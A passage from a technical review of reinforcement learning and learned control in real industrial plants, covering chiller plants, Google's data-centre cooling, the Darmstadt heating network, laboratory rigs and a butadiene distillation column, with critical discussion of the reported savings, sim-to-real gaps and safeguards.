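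$$\text{score} = \operatorname*{mean}_{r}\;\operatorname*{mean}_{d}\;\frac{|\text{predicted change}_{d,r} - \text{expected change}_{d,r}|}{n_r}$$

Here *r* runs over the relationships and *d* over the moments tested, and *n*<sub>r</sub> puts the relationships on a common scale. This score became the main criterion for deploying a new model.

The researchers cut the inputs from 176 available measurements to 50 and gave each group of predictions only the inputs it needed, so the networks could no longer infer the outcome from irrelevant readings. They accepted that this sometimes increased the average prediction error. The predictions still missed some effects, including those on the power used by the condenser-water pumps. The researchers then trained only on data from days when the policy was in control, because its exploration had varied the settings enough to separate their effects. This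 meant discarding about ten times as much data from rule-based control.

The tests score a model on how well it agrees with what the engineers already believe, so a model that had found a real exception would score badly. That is acceptable for basic physical relationships, but it means the validation depended on people who knew the plant well.

A newer project, described in *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026), had the same problem. The team built a simulator from a hotel's logs to train a controller for chilled-water valves. In the logs, valves are open when rooms are hot, because the existing controller opens them in response. For some units, the simulator reproduced this correlation but not the cooling effect of opening the valve. For most units, moving the valve in the simulator had no effect. The team abandoned the simulator, and the second version learns each night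 from recorded transitions while staying close to the policy already in use. It calculates valve positions for 104 units, but the software does not send them to the equipment. Ali and colleagues say that only a live pilot can show whether the policy does better than the existing controller.

### Three hours of exploration against a week of records

Google researchers had already measured how much varied data helps. In *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (2018), Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues controlled dozens of air-handling units on the server floor of a large data centre. Their software directly set each unit's fan and chilled-water valve to keep the air temperature and pressure near their targets while using as little power and water as possible.

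Their model is linear and predicts conditions 30 seconds ahead from the last five steps:

$$x_t = \sum_{k=1}^{5} A_k x_{t-k} + \sum_{k=1}^{5} B_k u_{t-k} + C\,d_{t-1}$$

The vector *x* holds temperatures and pressures, *u* holds fan speeds and valve openings, and *d* holds conditions the controller cannot change, such as server load. The software learns the matrices *A*<sub>k</sub>, *B*<sub>k</sub> and *C*. Lazic and colleagues kept the number of unknowns small by modeling each sensor's reading as dependent only on nearby units and by reusing coefficients wherever the layout repeats.

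To collect data, the researchers changed every fan speed and valve opening in small random steps for three hours, keeping them within a range that past operation had shown to be safe. The controller then used a model learned from this data for model predictive control (MPC).

They then compared three versions of the model, each in control for about a day. The first had learned from the three hours of random variation. The second had learned from a week of records under the old PID controllers, 56 times as much data. The third had learned from three hours of data from a controller that always chose what currently seemed best and never experimented. In comparable conditions, the first version had an average cost of 110, the second 118 and the third 140, in the units of the controller's own cost formula. The first version had a lower cost than the second in all four combinations of server load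 and water temperature. The third version had as many hours of data as the first, so its poor result suggests that its data lacked variety.

Each version ran for only one day, which is little evidence for a gap of 7%, and the first two averages were almost identical (115.9 and 116.6) before the adjustment for conditions. The comparison with the old PID controllers also compared one day with a week. Lazic and colleagues estimate the potential saving at about 9% of the cost of cooling the server floor and say a precise figure would need longer experiments. The PID controllers were cheaper when the servers were lightly loaded and the water was cool.

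Exploration was practical here because the plant responds quickly and the researchers knew a safe range in advance. On a distillation column, where effects on product quality may take many minutes to appear, three hours of exploration would yield much less information and could spoil product.

### A policy trained only on records

One later trial shows that old records can be enough to train a controller, at least with a lot of added physics. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on past data from a commercial data centre in China and used it to control the air-cooling units in two server rooms for more than 2,000 hours in all. They did not use a simulator. To make up for the narrow range of the data, they built in a map of which units affect which sensors and required the learned dynamics to be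 consistent when run backwards in time. They also penalised the policy during training for straying far from recorded actions.

Zhan and colleagues report energy savings of 14% to 21% over the units' default PID control, with no temperature violations. They first compared periods of several hours in May that had similar server loads. The 21% figure comes from comparing 24 hours in November, when the policy ran every unit in one room, with PID control in May. In a better comparison, they ran the policy on four units for 14 days in June and then PID control for the next 14. The policy used less energy at every level of server load.

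However, these percentages cover only the electricity used by the air-cooling units, not the chillers. The policy tended to slow the fans and open the chilled-water valves slightly further, which may have shifted some of the work to the chillers. Zhan and colleagues expect the wider valve openings to increase energy use on the water side only slightly, but the saving for the whole cooling system is probably smaller than 14% to 21%.

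At first the data centre's operator let the finished policy control only four of the 11 units in a room. After those tests went well, the operator let it control six units and later all of them. Validation was therefore a barrier at this site, but a small live trial was enough to overcome it.

The caution was reasonable. Zhan and colleagues also tested several existing algorithms on a small rig with 22 servers. Two of them, including a well-known method for learning from records, saved energy but did poorly at keeping the air below its temperature limit. An operator who looked only at the energy figures would have missed this problem.

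### Limits that nobody had written down

For the chiller plants, the managers' requirements became 59 limits on the settings and 24 on measured outcomes. Facility managers could easily look at a situation and say whether something was wrong. They had never needed to list every unacceptable situation in advance, still less as inequalities. One limit on a temperature *t*, in simplified notation, looked like this:

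$$t \le \min\bigl(T_{\max},\; 3 + L(o)\bigr), \qquad L(o) = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } o \le p \\ a - (a-b)\,\dfrac{o-p}{q-p} & \text{if } p < o < q \\ b & \text{if } o \ge q \end{cases}$$

The other symbols are sensor readings and values the manager chooses, some of which change over time. The base value *L* falls from *a* to *b* as the reading *o* rises from *p* to *q*. The formula then allows 3 degrees more, up to a maximum of *T*<sub>max</sub>. Operators would recognise this as ordinary practice, though few would have written it down this way.

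Sometimes the limits also combined to leave no permissible action, and the software returned control to the rule-based controller. Luo and colleagues then had to work out with Trane which limits conflicted and which ones the plant needed. They found other errors by comparing the two controllers' decisions. In several cases the policy would have chosen the same action as the rules if its limits had allowed it. Both controllers broke some limits because the written specification was stricter than the way the plant had always run.

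Luo and colleagues considered replacing the limits on outcomes with penalties in the reward, since managers tolerated small violations. But the managers could not say how much energy a given violation was worth. The filter doesn't require that figure, only the limit and a margin.

In the hotel project, Ali and colleagues found that a bonus in the reward function for using less energy than a target would reward the agent for keeping a valve closed while the rooms became uncomfortable, so they set the bonus to zero.

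Comfort was also the problem in a trial in an occupied house in Indiana. *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) reports how an RL controller and an MPC controller each set a heat pump's thermostat for about a month. After adjustment for the weather, MPC saved 18.1% of the energy (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 30.9%) and RL saved 20.9% (2.6% to 38.3%), compared with a thermostat that followed the occupants' chosen temperatures. The intervals are too wide to tell which controller saved more. The data also come from different winters, with MPC and the baseline measured in 2022–23 and RL in early 2025.

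The RL controller saved some energy by keeping the house colder. On one cold day the house was generally one to two degrees below the occupants' chosen temperature, and over the month they reported discomfort three times. Both controllers balanced comfort against energy use by applying a penalty for discomfort. The MPC controller adjusted its penalty every 12 hours to keep predicted dissatisfaction below 10%. That method did not work with the RL design, so Mulayim and colleagues used simulations to choose a fixed penalty by hand. It was probably too low for that house in that weather, although the controller did learn to prioritize comfort more as the month went on. A higher penalty might have reduced the energy savings.

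### Drifting sensors and slow decisions

Even a correct model of a cooling plant goes out of date. Scale and dirt build up in the heat exchangers over months, and efficiency jumps when someone cleans them. Temperature sensors drift, and their readings jump when a technician recalibrates them. During the trials, engineers also changed the software that turned the policy's decisions into commands. Luo and colleagues responded by retraining daily, automatically checking for missing or implausible readings, and doing a lot of manual inspection. The list of faults from the first site made the second much quicker to prepare.

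In one case the policy learned to save energy by exploiting a sensor error. The supply water had a limit of 45°F (7.2 °C) at the main sensor, but a chiller's own sensor read two degrees Fahrenheit higher. A chiller set to 45°F therefore delivered water that the main sensor measured at 43°F. The policy learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the reading at the main sensor to exactly 45°F. This is useful as long as the main sensor is the accurate one. The policy had learned only that the two readings differed, and if a technician had corrected the chiller's sensor, a setpoint of 47°F would have put the water above the limit until the networks learned the change.

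Some decisions had effects that lasted too long for the method to predict. To protect the equipment, a chiller should not be started or stopped more than once every two hours. Switching one off therefore requires a prediction that the others can carry the load for two hours, but the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead. Luo and colleagues used hand-written rules, based on past data and engineering judgement, for this decision, and the policy chose the remaining settings. They left out the order in which the chillers take turns because its effects unfold over weeks.

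Luo and colleagues can't say how much any of these remedies contributed. Testing one would have required running two versions of the policy side by side through enough different weather, and three months was too short. The 9% and 13% results therefore reflect the combined effect of learned predictions, engineers' rules and constant supervision by specialists. The researchers conclude that no off-the-shelf RL algorithm would have worked.

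### How much of it was still reinforcement learning

By the end, the chiller controller had lost much of what people associate with deep RL. It had no policy network, because such a network would have had trouble satisfying so many limits at once. It also had no long horizon. Instead of a discounted return, the networks predicted only

$$\frac{1}{3}\left(e_t + e_{t+1} + e_{t+2}\right)$$

where *e* is the plant's power during each five-minute step. Nothing after the first 15 minutes counted. Luo and colleagues chose a fixed window partly because facility managers find it easier to understand than a discount factor. The networks learned by ordinary regression on recorded outcomes.

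The method kept two parts of RL. The controller repeatedly acted on the plant, re-estimated the value of actions from the results and then favoured those with the best estimates, which is a form of policy iteration. It also explored on purpose, which produced the data from which the networks finally learned what the settings did. Because the window is so short, the method is close to a contextual bandit, a simpler learning problem in which only the immediate reward of each choice counts.

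The other trials are just as hard to classify. Lazic and colleagues call their work model-based RL, but their paper's title uses the term model predictive control (MPC), and so did a NeurIPS reviewer. Mulayim and colleagues call the boundary between RL and MPC "blurry". Their RL controller plans 24 hours ahead with a model, as MPC does, and differs mainly in that it keeps adjusting the model and its priorities from new data. Zhan and colleagues' method is the closest to standard deep RL. It uses a policy network and a learned estimate of long-term value, but the policy did not explore.

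The labels affect what the trials can show. The trials are good evidence that owners will accept learned control of setpoints, and even some experimentation, when a fallback is in place. They are much weaker evidence that RL can handle long chains of delayed consequences in a plant, which was the original reason people expected so much of it.

Planning beyond the current hour may not matter for many cooling plants. In the Brisbane simulations, Zhao and colleagues compared a standard deep RL algorithm with an exhaustive search that chose the settings that used the least energy in each hour, without considering later hours. Over a summer week, the chiller plant used 11,865 kWh with RL and 11,871 kWh with the search, a difference far smaller than the modelling error.

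Adding a large tank that stores chilled water changed the result. Electricity was cheap at midday and expensive in the evening, and the bill included a charge for the highest hourly power of the week. A controller now had to fill the tank hours before it needed the water, which a 15-minute window cannot capture. RL cut the cost by 7.8%, compared with 6.3% for the best hand-written rule and 17.4% for a schedule computed with perfect knowledge of the week ahead. RL learned to fill the tank at midday but hardly reduced the weekly peak, probably because the charge depends on a single hour and the algorithm could not connect that hour to its earlier decisions. A second training run, identical except for its random seed, saved only 4.0%, less than the rule.

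## Experiments that trained in simulation and then ran on real equipment

The controllers in the cooling-plant trials learned from live or recorded data from the plants they were meant to run. Researchers seldom test simulator-trained policies on real equipment. One team that did, at the Technical University of Darmstadt, published figures showing that its policy outperformed the existing rules in the simulator but did worse than them on the real plant.

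### The Darmstadt heating network

The university's ETA Research Factory has a hot-water network that serves production processes and the building. Two combined heat and power units burn gas to make heat and electricity, and a gas boiler makes only heat. The factory uses the electricity or feeds it into the grid. A storage tank keeps heat for later, so the units can run when electricity is expensive. A second tank, between the heat producers and the consumers, acts as a buffer that the controller cannot operate directly. The water should reach 70 °C when the factory is in production mode and 55 °C otherwise.

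*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*, by Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, describes a policy that took over the supervisory layer of this network. Every three minutes, it chose one of 81 (3⁴) combinations of settings for four components. The two heat and power units and the boiler could each be off or run at either of two temperature setpoints, and the storage tank could charge, discharge or do nothing. The software removed any action that would stop a heat and power unit within three hours of its start.

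Removing invalid actions from a policy's options, called action masking, can greatly improve its performance. In the simulated recycling plant of *Balancing Specialization and Centralization*, the learned policies scored well below zero without masking and above zero with it, though a simple hand-written rule still outscored all of them.

In Darmstadt, low-level controllers kept running the pumps and valves. If the temperature in the middle of the buffer tank left its permitted range (45 to 85 °C in production mode), the old rules took over until it returned to that range, and then the policy resumed automatically.

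The policy trained in a physical model of the network that also included the plant's own control logic. *Framework for the Development and Sim2Real Transfer of Control Strategies*, by Lademann, Clement and colleagues, tested an earlier version of this model over 24 hours and found that it underestimated electricity use by 13.3% and gas use by 11.6%. For the RL trial, the researchers calibrated the model until its totals over two days were within 6% of measured electricity use and 5% of measured gas use. Several fitted parameters ended up at the edge of their allowed ranges, which suggests that the model was missing something or that some measurements were wrong.

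### An 18% saving that disappeared

| Measure | Simulator, rules | Simulator, RL | Real network, rules | Real network, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (ct/kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall in supply temperature (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency (%) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| Mean run of a heat and power unit (hours) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| CO₂ emissions (g/kWh) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |
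| Total reward | −1,839 | −1,345 | −95 | −297 |

The simulated test lasted 90 days and the real one three days, so the total rewards are comparable only within each setting. In the simulator, RL cut operating costs by 18%. On the real network, it cost about 4% more than the rules and its water fell much further below the target temperature, while it kept only a small advantage in emissions.

The test on real equipment produced one three-day result for each controller. The researchers gave both controllers the same heat demand, electricity demand and operating mode, but could not start them from the same storage temperatures. In a test this short, heat already in the tanks can affect the result, so the cost difference of 0.3 ct/kWh is weak evidence that one controller is cheaper to run. The difference in temperature shortfall is larger and harder to attribute to the starting temperatures.

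The reversal happened partly because the old rule-based controller was cheaper and more efficient on the real network than in the simulator. Its temperature shortfall was 1.1 K in both settings, so the simulator was badly wrong about temperature only for the new controller.

A plausible reason is that the researchers judged the simulator by its total gas and electricity use, and a model can get totals right while getting temperatures wrong from one minute to the next. The policy also relied heavily on the simulator's weakest part, the storage tank, and kept reversing the flow through it. The tank's state is the hardest in the network to measure, because hot water lies above cold and three sensors are too few to show how much heat it holds. Lademann, Vincent and colleagues do not test this explanation, but they identify the storage measurements as a problem.

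The trial shows why an owner would be right to reject simulated savings as validation. The predicted saving was about three times the simulator's error on energy use, a margin that would have looked comfortable. The trial does not show that validation blocked a deployment, because no owner turned this policy down.

### How a weighted reward produced odd behaviour

The policy kept the storage tank constantly in use, frequently switching it between charging and discharging. It never ran one of the two heat and power units. It also made no use of changes in the electricity price, although exploiting them is the main economic reason to have the tank.

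It behaved this way in the simulator as well as on the real network, so the simulation-to-reality gap cannot be the cause. The likelier cause is the way the researchers had specified the task. They used a weighted sum, the usual way to combine several objectives into one reward. In simplified form:

$$r_t = -\left(C_t + w_T\,\Delta T_t + w_S\,N_t\right)$$

*C* is the operating cost in euros, Δ*T* is the temperature error and *N* is the number of times a unit switches on. The weights *w*<sub>T</sub> and *w*<sub>S</sub> convert kelvins and starts into euros. The full version also had penalties for runs that were too short and for episodes that ended early. Gas, electricity and maintenance have known prices, but slightly cool water does not. The researchers used the rule-based controller as a reference to choose reasonable weights.

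The table below compares two ways of running such a network for a day. All the numbers are invented. One plan starts extra units when the electricity price is high. The other runs one unit steadily and uses the tank to smooth out the temperature.

| Invented day | Follow prices | Run steadily |
|---|---|---|
| Operating cost | €88 | €96 |
| Temperature error, at €1.50 per kelvin-hour | 6 K·h = €9 | 2 K·h = €3 |
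| Unit starts, at €2 each | 2 = €4 | 0 |
| Reversals of the storage tank, no charge | 2 | 30 |
| Total penalty | €101 | €99 |

The steady plan has the lower total, even though it costs €8 more to operate. If the temperature weight were half as large, the price-following plan would have the lower total, at €96.50 against €97.50. At the original weight, a charge of 10 cents per reversal would also favour the price-following plan, raising its total to €101.20 and the steady plan's to €102. The reward in Darmstadt penalised switch-ons, so a tank that was already active could probably reverse its flow without penalty.

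Delay also works against following prices. Suppose that running an extra unit at noon burns €20 of gas, earns €12 from electricity at once, and stores heat that saves €16 of gas 12 hours later. The plan makes €8 overall. But 12 hours is 240 decisions at three-minute intervals, and with a discount factor γ of 0.99 the later saving counts for only

$$16 \times 0.99^{240} \approx 1.4$$

With a lower discount factor γ, the plan appears to lose €6.60, and the algorithm learns to avoid it. With γ at 0.999, the later saving counts for €12.60, and the plan appears to make €4.60. The choice of γ can therefore determine whether the storage tank appears worth using. The Darmstadt researchers used an automated search to choose γ.

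The researchers attribute the policy's behaviour to three connected causes. The policy received current prices but no forecasts of prices or demand, so it could not anticipate a better time to run. The reward weights and the delay in the savings may have given it too little incentive to reduce long-term cost. The discount factor gave too little weight to future rewards. The researchers did not retrain the policy while changing one of these at a time, so how much each contributed is unknown.

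*AI for the operational optimization of energy systems* (Panten, 2025) lists similar weaknesses of deep RL, including sensitivity to reward design and poor performance on delayed effects and unit commitment (deciding which machines to run and when). Panten runs a company that sells optimisation software for energy systems, so he has a commercial interest in the choice of method, but the Darmstadt policy had the same problems.

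Better weights and forecasts might have led the policy to follow prices, but would not necessarily have kept the real water warm, because the policy had already kept the water slightly warmer than the rules did in the simulator.

### Learning directly on small equipment

Two laboratory trials avoided the simulation-to-reality gap by training on the equipment itself. In both, the equipment was cheap and responded quickly.

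Lawrence, Forbes and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Shallow Controllers*, used RL to tune a PID controller on a rig at Honeywell, which makes industrial control systems. A pump raises water into an upper tank, the water drains back into a lower one, and the controller has to hold the upper level at a setpoint. The policy was the PID controller itself. It had only four adjustable numbers: the three usual gains and one that limits the build-up of accumulated error when the pump reaches its maximum. A neural network estimated how good each action was, and the algorithm used those estimates to adjust the four numbers. The reward penalised the error and changes in the control signal:

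$$r_t = -\left(|e_t| + 0.1\,(\Delta u_t)^2\right)$$

The researchers changed the setpoint about every four minutes and let the algorithm learn from the response. If control became too poor, the software could return to settings known to be stable. In three experiments with different starting gains or pump limits, performance peaked within 40 minutes, compared with the 23 days that Nian and colleagues calculated for their pump. Lawrence, Forbes and colleagues attribute the fast learning partly to the small number of parameters and partly to the PID controller's structure, which is already designed to track a setpoint.

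The RL-tuned controller's total error after a setpoint change was about 18% lower than with a standard tuning rule by Skogestad and 27% lower than with Honeywell's automatic tuner. The comparison favours RL somewhat, because only the RL method was designed to minimise this error directly, and it had been trained on similar setpoint changes. Honeywell's tuner also needed only about ten minutes. For a single loop that already works, the improvement may not justify the extra effort. The researchers also say it is still unclear how to reconfigure the algorithm when it fails to learn.

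*The Crucial Role of Problem Formulation in Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Schäfer, Krau and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on a helicopter testbed, a beam with two rotors that tilts about one axis. The policy sets the rotor voltage ten times a second to bring the beam to a target angle. The researchers used a simulator to find a good formulation of the task, then trained a policy from scratch on the real machine. The trial therefore measures whether a simulator can predict how long training will take, but not how well a trained policy transfers.

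A reinforcement learning algorithm controlling a laboratory rotor needed an average of 26,000 steps, or 43 minutes of operation, to bring the average error down to 4° in simulation. On the real machine it needed 200,000 steps, or about five and a half hours. The real experiment was run only once, but the ten simulated runs typically varied by only about 9,000 steps, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Five and a half hours is acceptable for a laboratory rotor, but a similar, nearly eightfold increase in learning time would be a serious problem on a distillation column.

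How the task was formulated mattered more than the choice of setting. With the original formulation, none of ten simulated runs reached 4° within a million steps. Rescaling the inputs and outputs to between −1 and 1 was enough for all ten to reach it, in an average of 63,000 steps.

An improved formulation was faster still, but its policy swung the motors between extremes and used an average of 21.5 volts out of a possible 24. A simulated motor doesn't overheat or wear out, so training did not penalise this behaviour. Before the policy controlled a real motor, Schäfer and colleagues added a penalty for variation in the voltage over the previous second. This was easy to add because they knew what would damage the machine. The average voltage fell to 4.3 volts, while the error rose only from 3.05° to 3.08°.

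### Calibration, randomisation and fine-tuning

Researchers have three main ways to narrow the simulation-to-reality gap, and a small invented example shows what each can repair. Suppose a controller tries to remove a temperature error *e* in one step by moving a valve by *ke*. The temperature responds in proportion to a gain *b*, so the remaining error is

$$e' = (1 - bk)\,e$$

If the simulator assumes that the gain *b* is 1, training gives *k* = 1, which removes the whole error. If the real gain is 1.4, the same policy overshoots by 40%.

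Calibration means measuring the real plant and correcting the simulator to match. Engineers would find that the gain *b* is 1.4, retrain the policy and get *k* = 0.71, which again removes the whole error. Calibration corrects wrong numbers in a model that has the right structure. If the real temperature responds one step late and the simulator has no delay, no value of *b* will fix the mismatch. With this delay, a policy with *k* = 1 and a gain of 1 would correct the same error twice and overshoot by the size of the original error.

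Randomisation, which robot builders already use, would vary *b* during training. If training minimises the average squared error, the best setting is

$$k = \frac{\mathbb{E}[b]}{\mathbb{E}[b^2]}$$

When *b* is spread evenly within 30% of 1, *k* is 0.97 and the policy hardly changes. With a spread of 90%, *k* falls to 0.79. This policy overshoots by only 10% when the real gain is 1.4, but it leaves 21% of the error uncorrected when the simulator was right. Randomisation can thus make a policy safer under unknown conditions but somewhat less effective under the expected ones.

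A policy that also receives recent measurements can avoid some of this loss by adapting to how the equipment responds. *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Experiment Design in Parameter Identification of Mechatronic Systems* (2026) uses this approach on the same type of helicopter testbed. The simulator's physical parameters change by up to 30% at the start of each training episode, and the policy receives the last 80 angle measurements and voltages. Its task is to produce calibration data by choosing voltages that reveal the machine's true parameters.

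Researchers can also randomise sensor errors in simulation. *How to Model Your Crazyflie Brushless* (2026), a study of a small drone, added errors of up to 15° to the simulated tilt measurements to imitate a badly aligned sensor. The study trained controllers with different amounts of randomisation and flew them on the real drone without further training, to show the remaining gap between simulation and reality.

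Fine-tuning, or further training on the real equipment, can correct for effects the simulator lacks, such as the delay, if the policy's inputs contain enough information to detect them. Lademann, Vincent and colleagues think learning on the Darmstadt network would be feasible with safe ways to explore and algorithms that need little data. They also plan to try training from operating records, which would reduce their need for a detailed simulator.

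None of these methods guarantees that a policy will transfer to real equipment. But imperfect transfer does not necessarily prevent deployment, since the policy deployed on the ENEOS Materials column also trained in a simulator.

### When the plant changes

Simulators go out of date, just as the models of the cooling plants did. In the valve example, wear or dirt might lower the gain from 1 to 0.6. The policy with *k* = 1 would then leave 40% of the error after each step. Randomisation helps if the training range included gains that low. Otherwise, someone has to recalibrate the simulator and retrain the policy.

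Larger changes can make the old policy unusable. If the Darmstadt factory added a third heat and power unit with the same three options, the number of possible actions would rise from 81 to 243, and the existing network would have no output for the new unit. A new electricity tariff would change the reward. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* warns that such changes may require engineers to adapt the simulator, retrain the policy and search again for good training settings. Each search needs many simulated runs, which are slow because the model has to simulate both sudden switching and gradual heating. Manufacturers often do not disclose how their equipment's internal controls work, so engineers may have to infer part of the model from measurements.

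The simulation-to-reality gap is therefore a recurring cost as well as a technical problem. An engineer can often adapt a rule-based controller to a new unit by adjusting a setpoint or adding a rule. A company that builds walking robots can spread the cost of a good simulator over many identical machines, but the Darmstadt model describes a single heating network.

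## Plants where a learned controller stayed in service

The Darmstadt policy controlled real equipment for three days, but a few owners have kept learned controllers running for months or years. Some have described what they required before handing over control. The best-known cases are the cooling plants of Google's data centres, a distillation column in Japan and a gas-treatment unit in Saudi Arabia.

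### Google's cooling plants

Data-centre operators measure efficiency by power usage effectiveness (PUE), the energy used by the whole building divided by the energy used by its computers. A PUE of 1.12 means cooling, power conversion and other overheads add 12% to the computers' consumption.

*DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes a system that recommended settings to the staff. One group of neural networks, trained on past readings from thousands of sensors, predicted future power usage effectiveness (PUE). Two more groups predicted the temperature and pressure in the data centre over the next hour, so that the software could avoid settings that would break an operating limit.

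Jim Gao, who helped design Google's cooling plants, recalls the trial in the Sequoia Capital podcast interview *Phaidra’s Jim Gao on Building the Fourth Industrial Revolution with Reinforcement Learning*. Engineers reviewed each recommendation and entered it by hand. Some recommendations looked so odd that Gao and the operators at a site in Iowa assumed the networks had learned the wrong thing. They tried the settings anyway, and energy use dropped. Gao now runs Phaidra, which sells learned controllers to industrial plants, so he has a commercial interest in the story.

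The trial cut the energy used for cooling by 40%. Evans and Gao show a typical day on which PUE fell when staff turned the recommendations on and rose again when they turned them off. The plant was the same throughout this comparison and the weather nearly the same, but they do not say how many such days there were. They report a 15% cut in total overhead, which implies that cooling made up about three-eighths of the overhead (0.15 ÷ 0.40). At a data centre with a PUE of 1.12, a 15% cut would bring the PUE to about 1.10 and reduce total electricity use by 1.6%.

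These networks learned from old records, as did the networks in the Trane trials, which had learned very little about the effect of each setting. Gao mentions that Google's operators constantly made small changes to the plants and adjusted the rules, so their records may have contained more of the variation that a network needs.

The operators themselves asked for a system that did more than make recommendations. The recommendations had taught them some better practices, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines, but took too much work to carry out. According to Gao, the operators were tired of checking their email every 15 minutes. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the system that followed, which directly controlled the cooling in several data centres. Every five minutes, software in the cloud read the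 sensors, predicted the effects of possible actions and sent the best permissible one to the plant.

The plants used 12% less energy per unit of cooling than in the past when direct control began, and about 30% less nine months later. Gamble and Gao attribute the increased savings to training data, which grew from about 12 million examples to more than 80 million over roughly the same period. That is plausible, but the weather was also changing. Cooling takes less power in winter, and one operator praised the system for learning to exploit cold weather. Gamble and Gao describe no adjustment for the seasons. Luo and colleagues saw savings grow in the same way at Trane's sites and could not separate the causes.

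### Eight safeguards and a narrower range

Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards and explain only a few, but the purpose of the others is fairly clear from how such a plant can fail.

| Safeguard | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| The software estimates its confidence in each action and discards the doubtful ones | An action that looks cheap only because the networks have seen little like it |
| The cloud software checks the chosen action against the operators' limits, and the local control system checks it again against its own | A fault in the cloud software or a corrupted command |
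| The cloud and the plant stay in constant communication | A lost connection that leaves the plant running on old instructions |
| The system monitors the limits continuously | An action that passed every check and still had a bad result |
| A violation triggers an automatic switch to a neutral state | A problem that develops before anyone reacts |
| The switch happens smoothly | A sudden jump in settings, which could upset the plant |
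| The old rules stand ready as a backup | A plant with no working controller once the learned one is off |
| Operators can override the system at any time | Trouble that a person notices and the software does not |

The double check is most useful against software faults. It gives less protection against a limit that nobody thought to write down, because an action can satisfy both lists and still be a bad idea. Missing limits of this kind were a recurring problem at Trane's sites.

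Google also confined the system to a narrower operating range than necessary. Gamble and Gao acknowledge that this gave up some energy savings for safety and reliability, and they planned to widen the range as the technology matured. They do not say how much energy the wider range would have saved. In the invented chiller example from the Trane trials, the safety margin ruled out a setting that would have used 370 kW instead of 390, a difference of about 5%. The drop in Google's reported savings from 40% in 2016 to 30% in 2018 does not show the effect of the narrower range, because the two figures come from different sites, measures and baselines.

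An owner restricted a working system and its developers recorded why, which is better evidence of a barrier than a list of barriers in a review article. The restriction reduced the system's benefit but did not prevent its deployment. The advisory stage ended partly because it took up too much of the operators' time.

Google's current use of the system is hard to establish. The company's current page on data-centre sustainability, *Driving sustainable innovation for society*, gives an average PUE of 1.09 for 2025 but does not mention learned cooling control. Data Centre Magazine (2026) describes the system in the present tense and dates its use across Google's whole fleet to 2016, but in that year Evans and Gao reported only a live test and a plan to extend it. The magazine also misreports their 15% cut in overhead as a 15% improvement in PUE, which would take a PUE of 1.12 below the physical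 minimum of 1.0. The public record therefore supports several months of direct control in 2017 and 2018 but provides much less evidence about the years since.

Like Google, Meta has used RL to control cooling in its data centres. *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024), published by Meta, reports that this reduced both energy and water use.

### Two valves on a butadiene column

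The longest record comes from a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. JSR owned the plant until April 2022, when it sold the business that became ENEOS Materials. One of the plant's distillation columns purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, by separating it from substances with similar boiling points. The column can use waste heat as well as steam, so better use of the waste heat saves steam. But the liquid in the column has to stay near a target level, because fluctuations can spoil the product. A sudden change in the weather can make it hard to save steam and hold the level at the same time.

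Operators handled this by adjusting two valves about every 15 minutes. In *"A world's first" is now routine*, published by Yokogawa, which supplies the plant's control system, the production team says it had tried and failed to automate the valves with conventional and advanced control. According to Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*, the column still made acceptable product at reasonable cost most of the time, with occasional brief upsets.

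Yokogawa proposed the project in 2020 because it wanted a real plant for factorial kernel dynamic policy programming (FKDPP), an algorithm it had developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. "Factorial" means that the policy chooses a move for each valve separately. With ten valves and five possible moves for each, there are nearly 10 million combinations but only 50 individual moves to evaluate. With two valves there are only 25 combinations, so this column hardly needed that feature. "Kernel" means that the algorithm estimates the value of a new situation from similar ones seen in training.

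Dynamic policy programming keeps each update of the policy small. In outline, the new probability of taking action *a* in state *s* is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)\, e^{\eta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_b \pi_{\text{old}}(b \mid s)\, e^{\eta Q(s,b)}}$$

where *Q* is the estimated return and η sets the size of the step. Suppose the policy is equally likely to open a valve slightly or leave it alone, and the estimate for opening it is higher by 1. With η at 0.5, the probability of opening it rises from 50% to 62%. An algorithm that always took the best-looking action would go straight to 100%. After five such updates the probability reaches 92%, provided the estimate keeps pointing the same way. Early mistakes in the estimates therefore do less damage, which helps when training data are limited.

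The algorithm had already controlled a simulated chemical plant and a laboratory rig with three water tanks. Yokogawa (2022) describes the steps that took it to a real column:

1. Engineers built a simulator of the column from its design information, and the policy trained there.
2. They compared the policy's choices with past operating data, including periods when something had gone wrong.
3. They ran it on live data and asked whether the control was stable, whether the product met its specification and whether veteran operators were satisfied with the instructions.
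4. They connected the policy to the control system, with the existing interlocks in place and a planned response to any malfunction.

ENEOS Materials manager Yoshiro Sakura gave more detail in a talk at Yokogawa's 2026 user conference. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports the talk, in coverage that Yokogawa sponsored. If engineers could not explain the policy's behaviour, or its energy benefit was unclear, they trained it further. Operators then spent six months reviewing its recommendations and manually entering the ones they accepted.

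Unlike old records, those six months showed what followed from the policy's own moves. If the advice came as often as the operators had been adjusting the valves, the policy would have made about 17,500 recommendations in that time. But operators entered only the moves they accepted, so there is no evidence of what the rejected moves would have done. Gao's experience in Iowa suggests that some of the best moves could be among those rejected.

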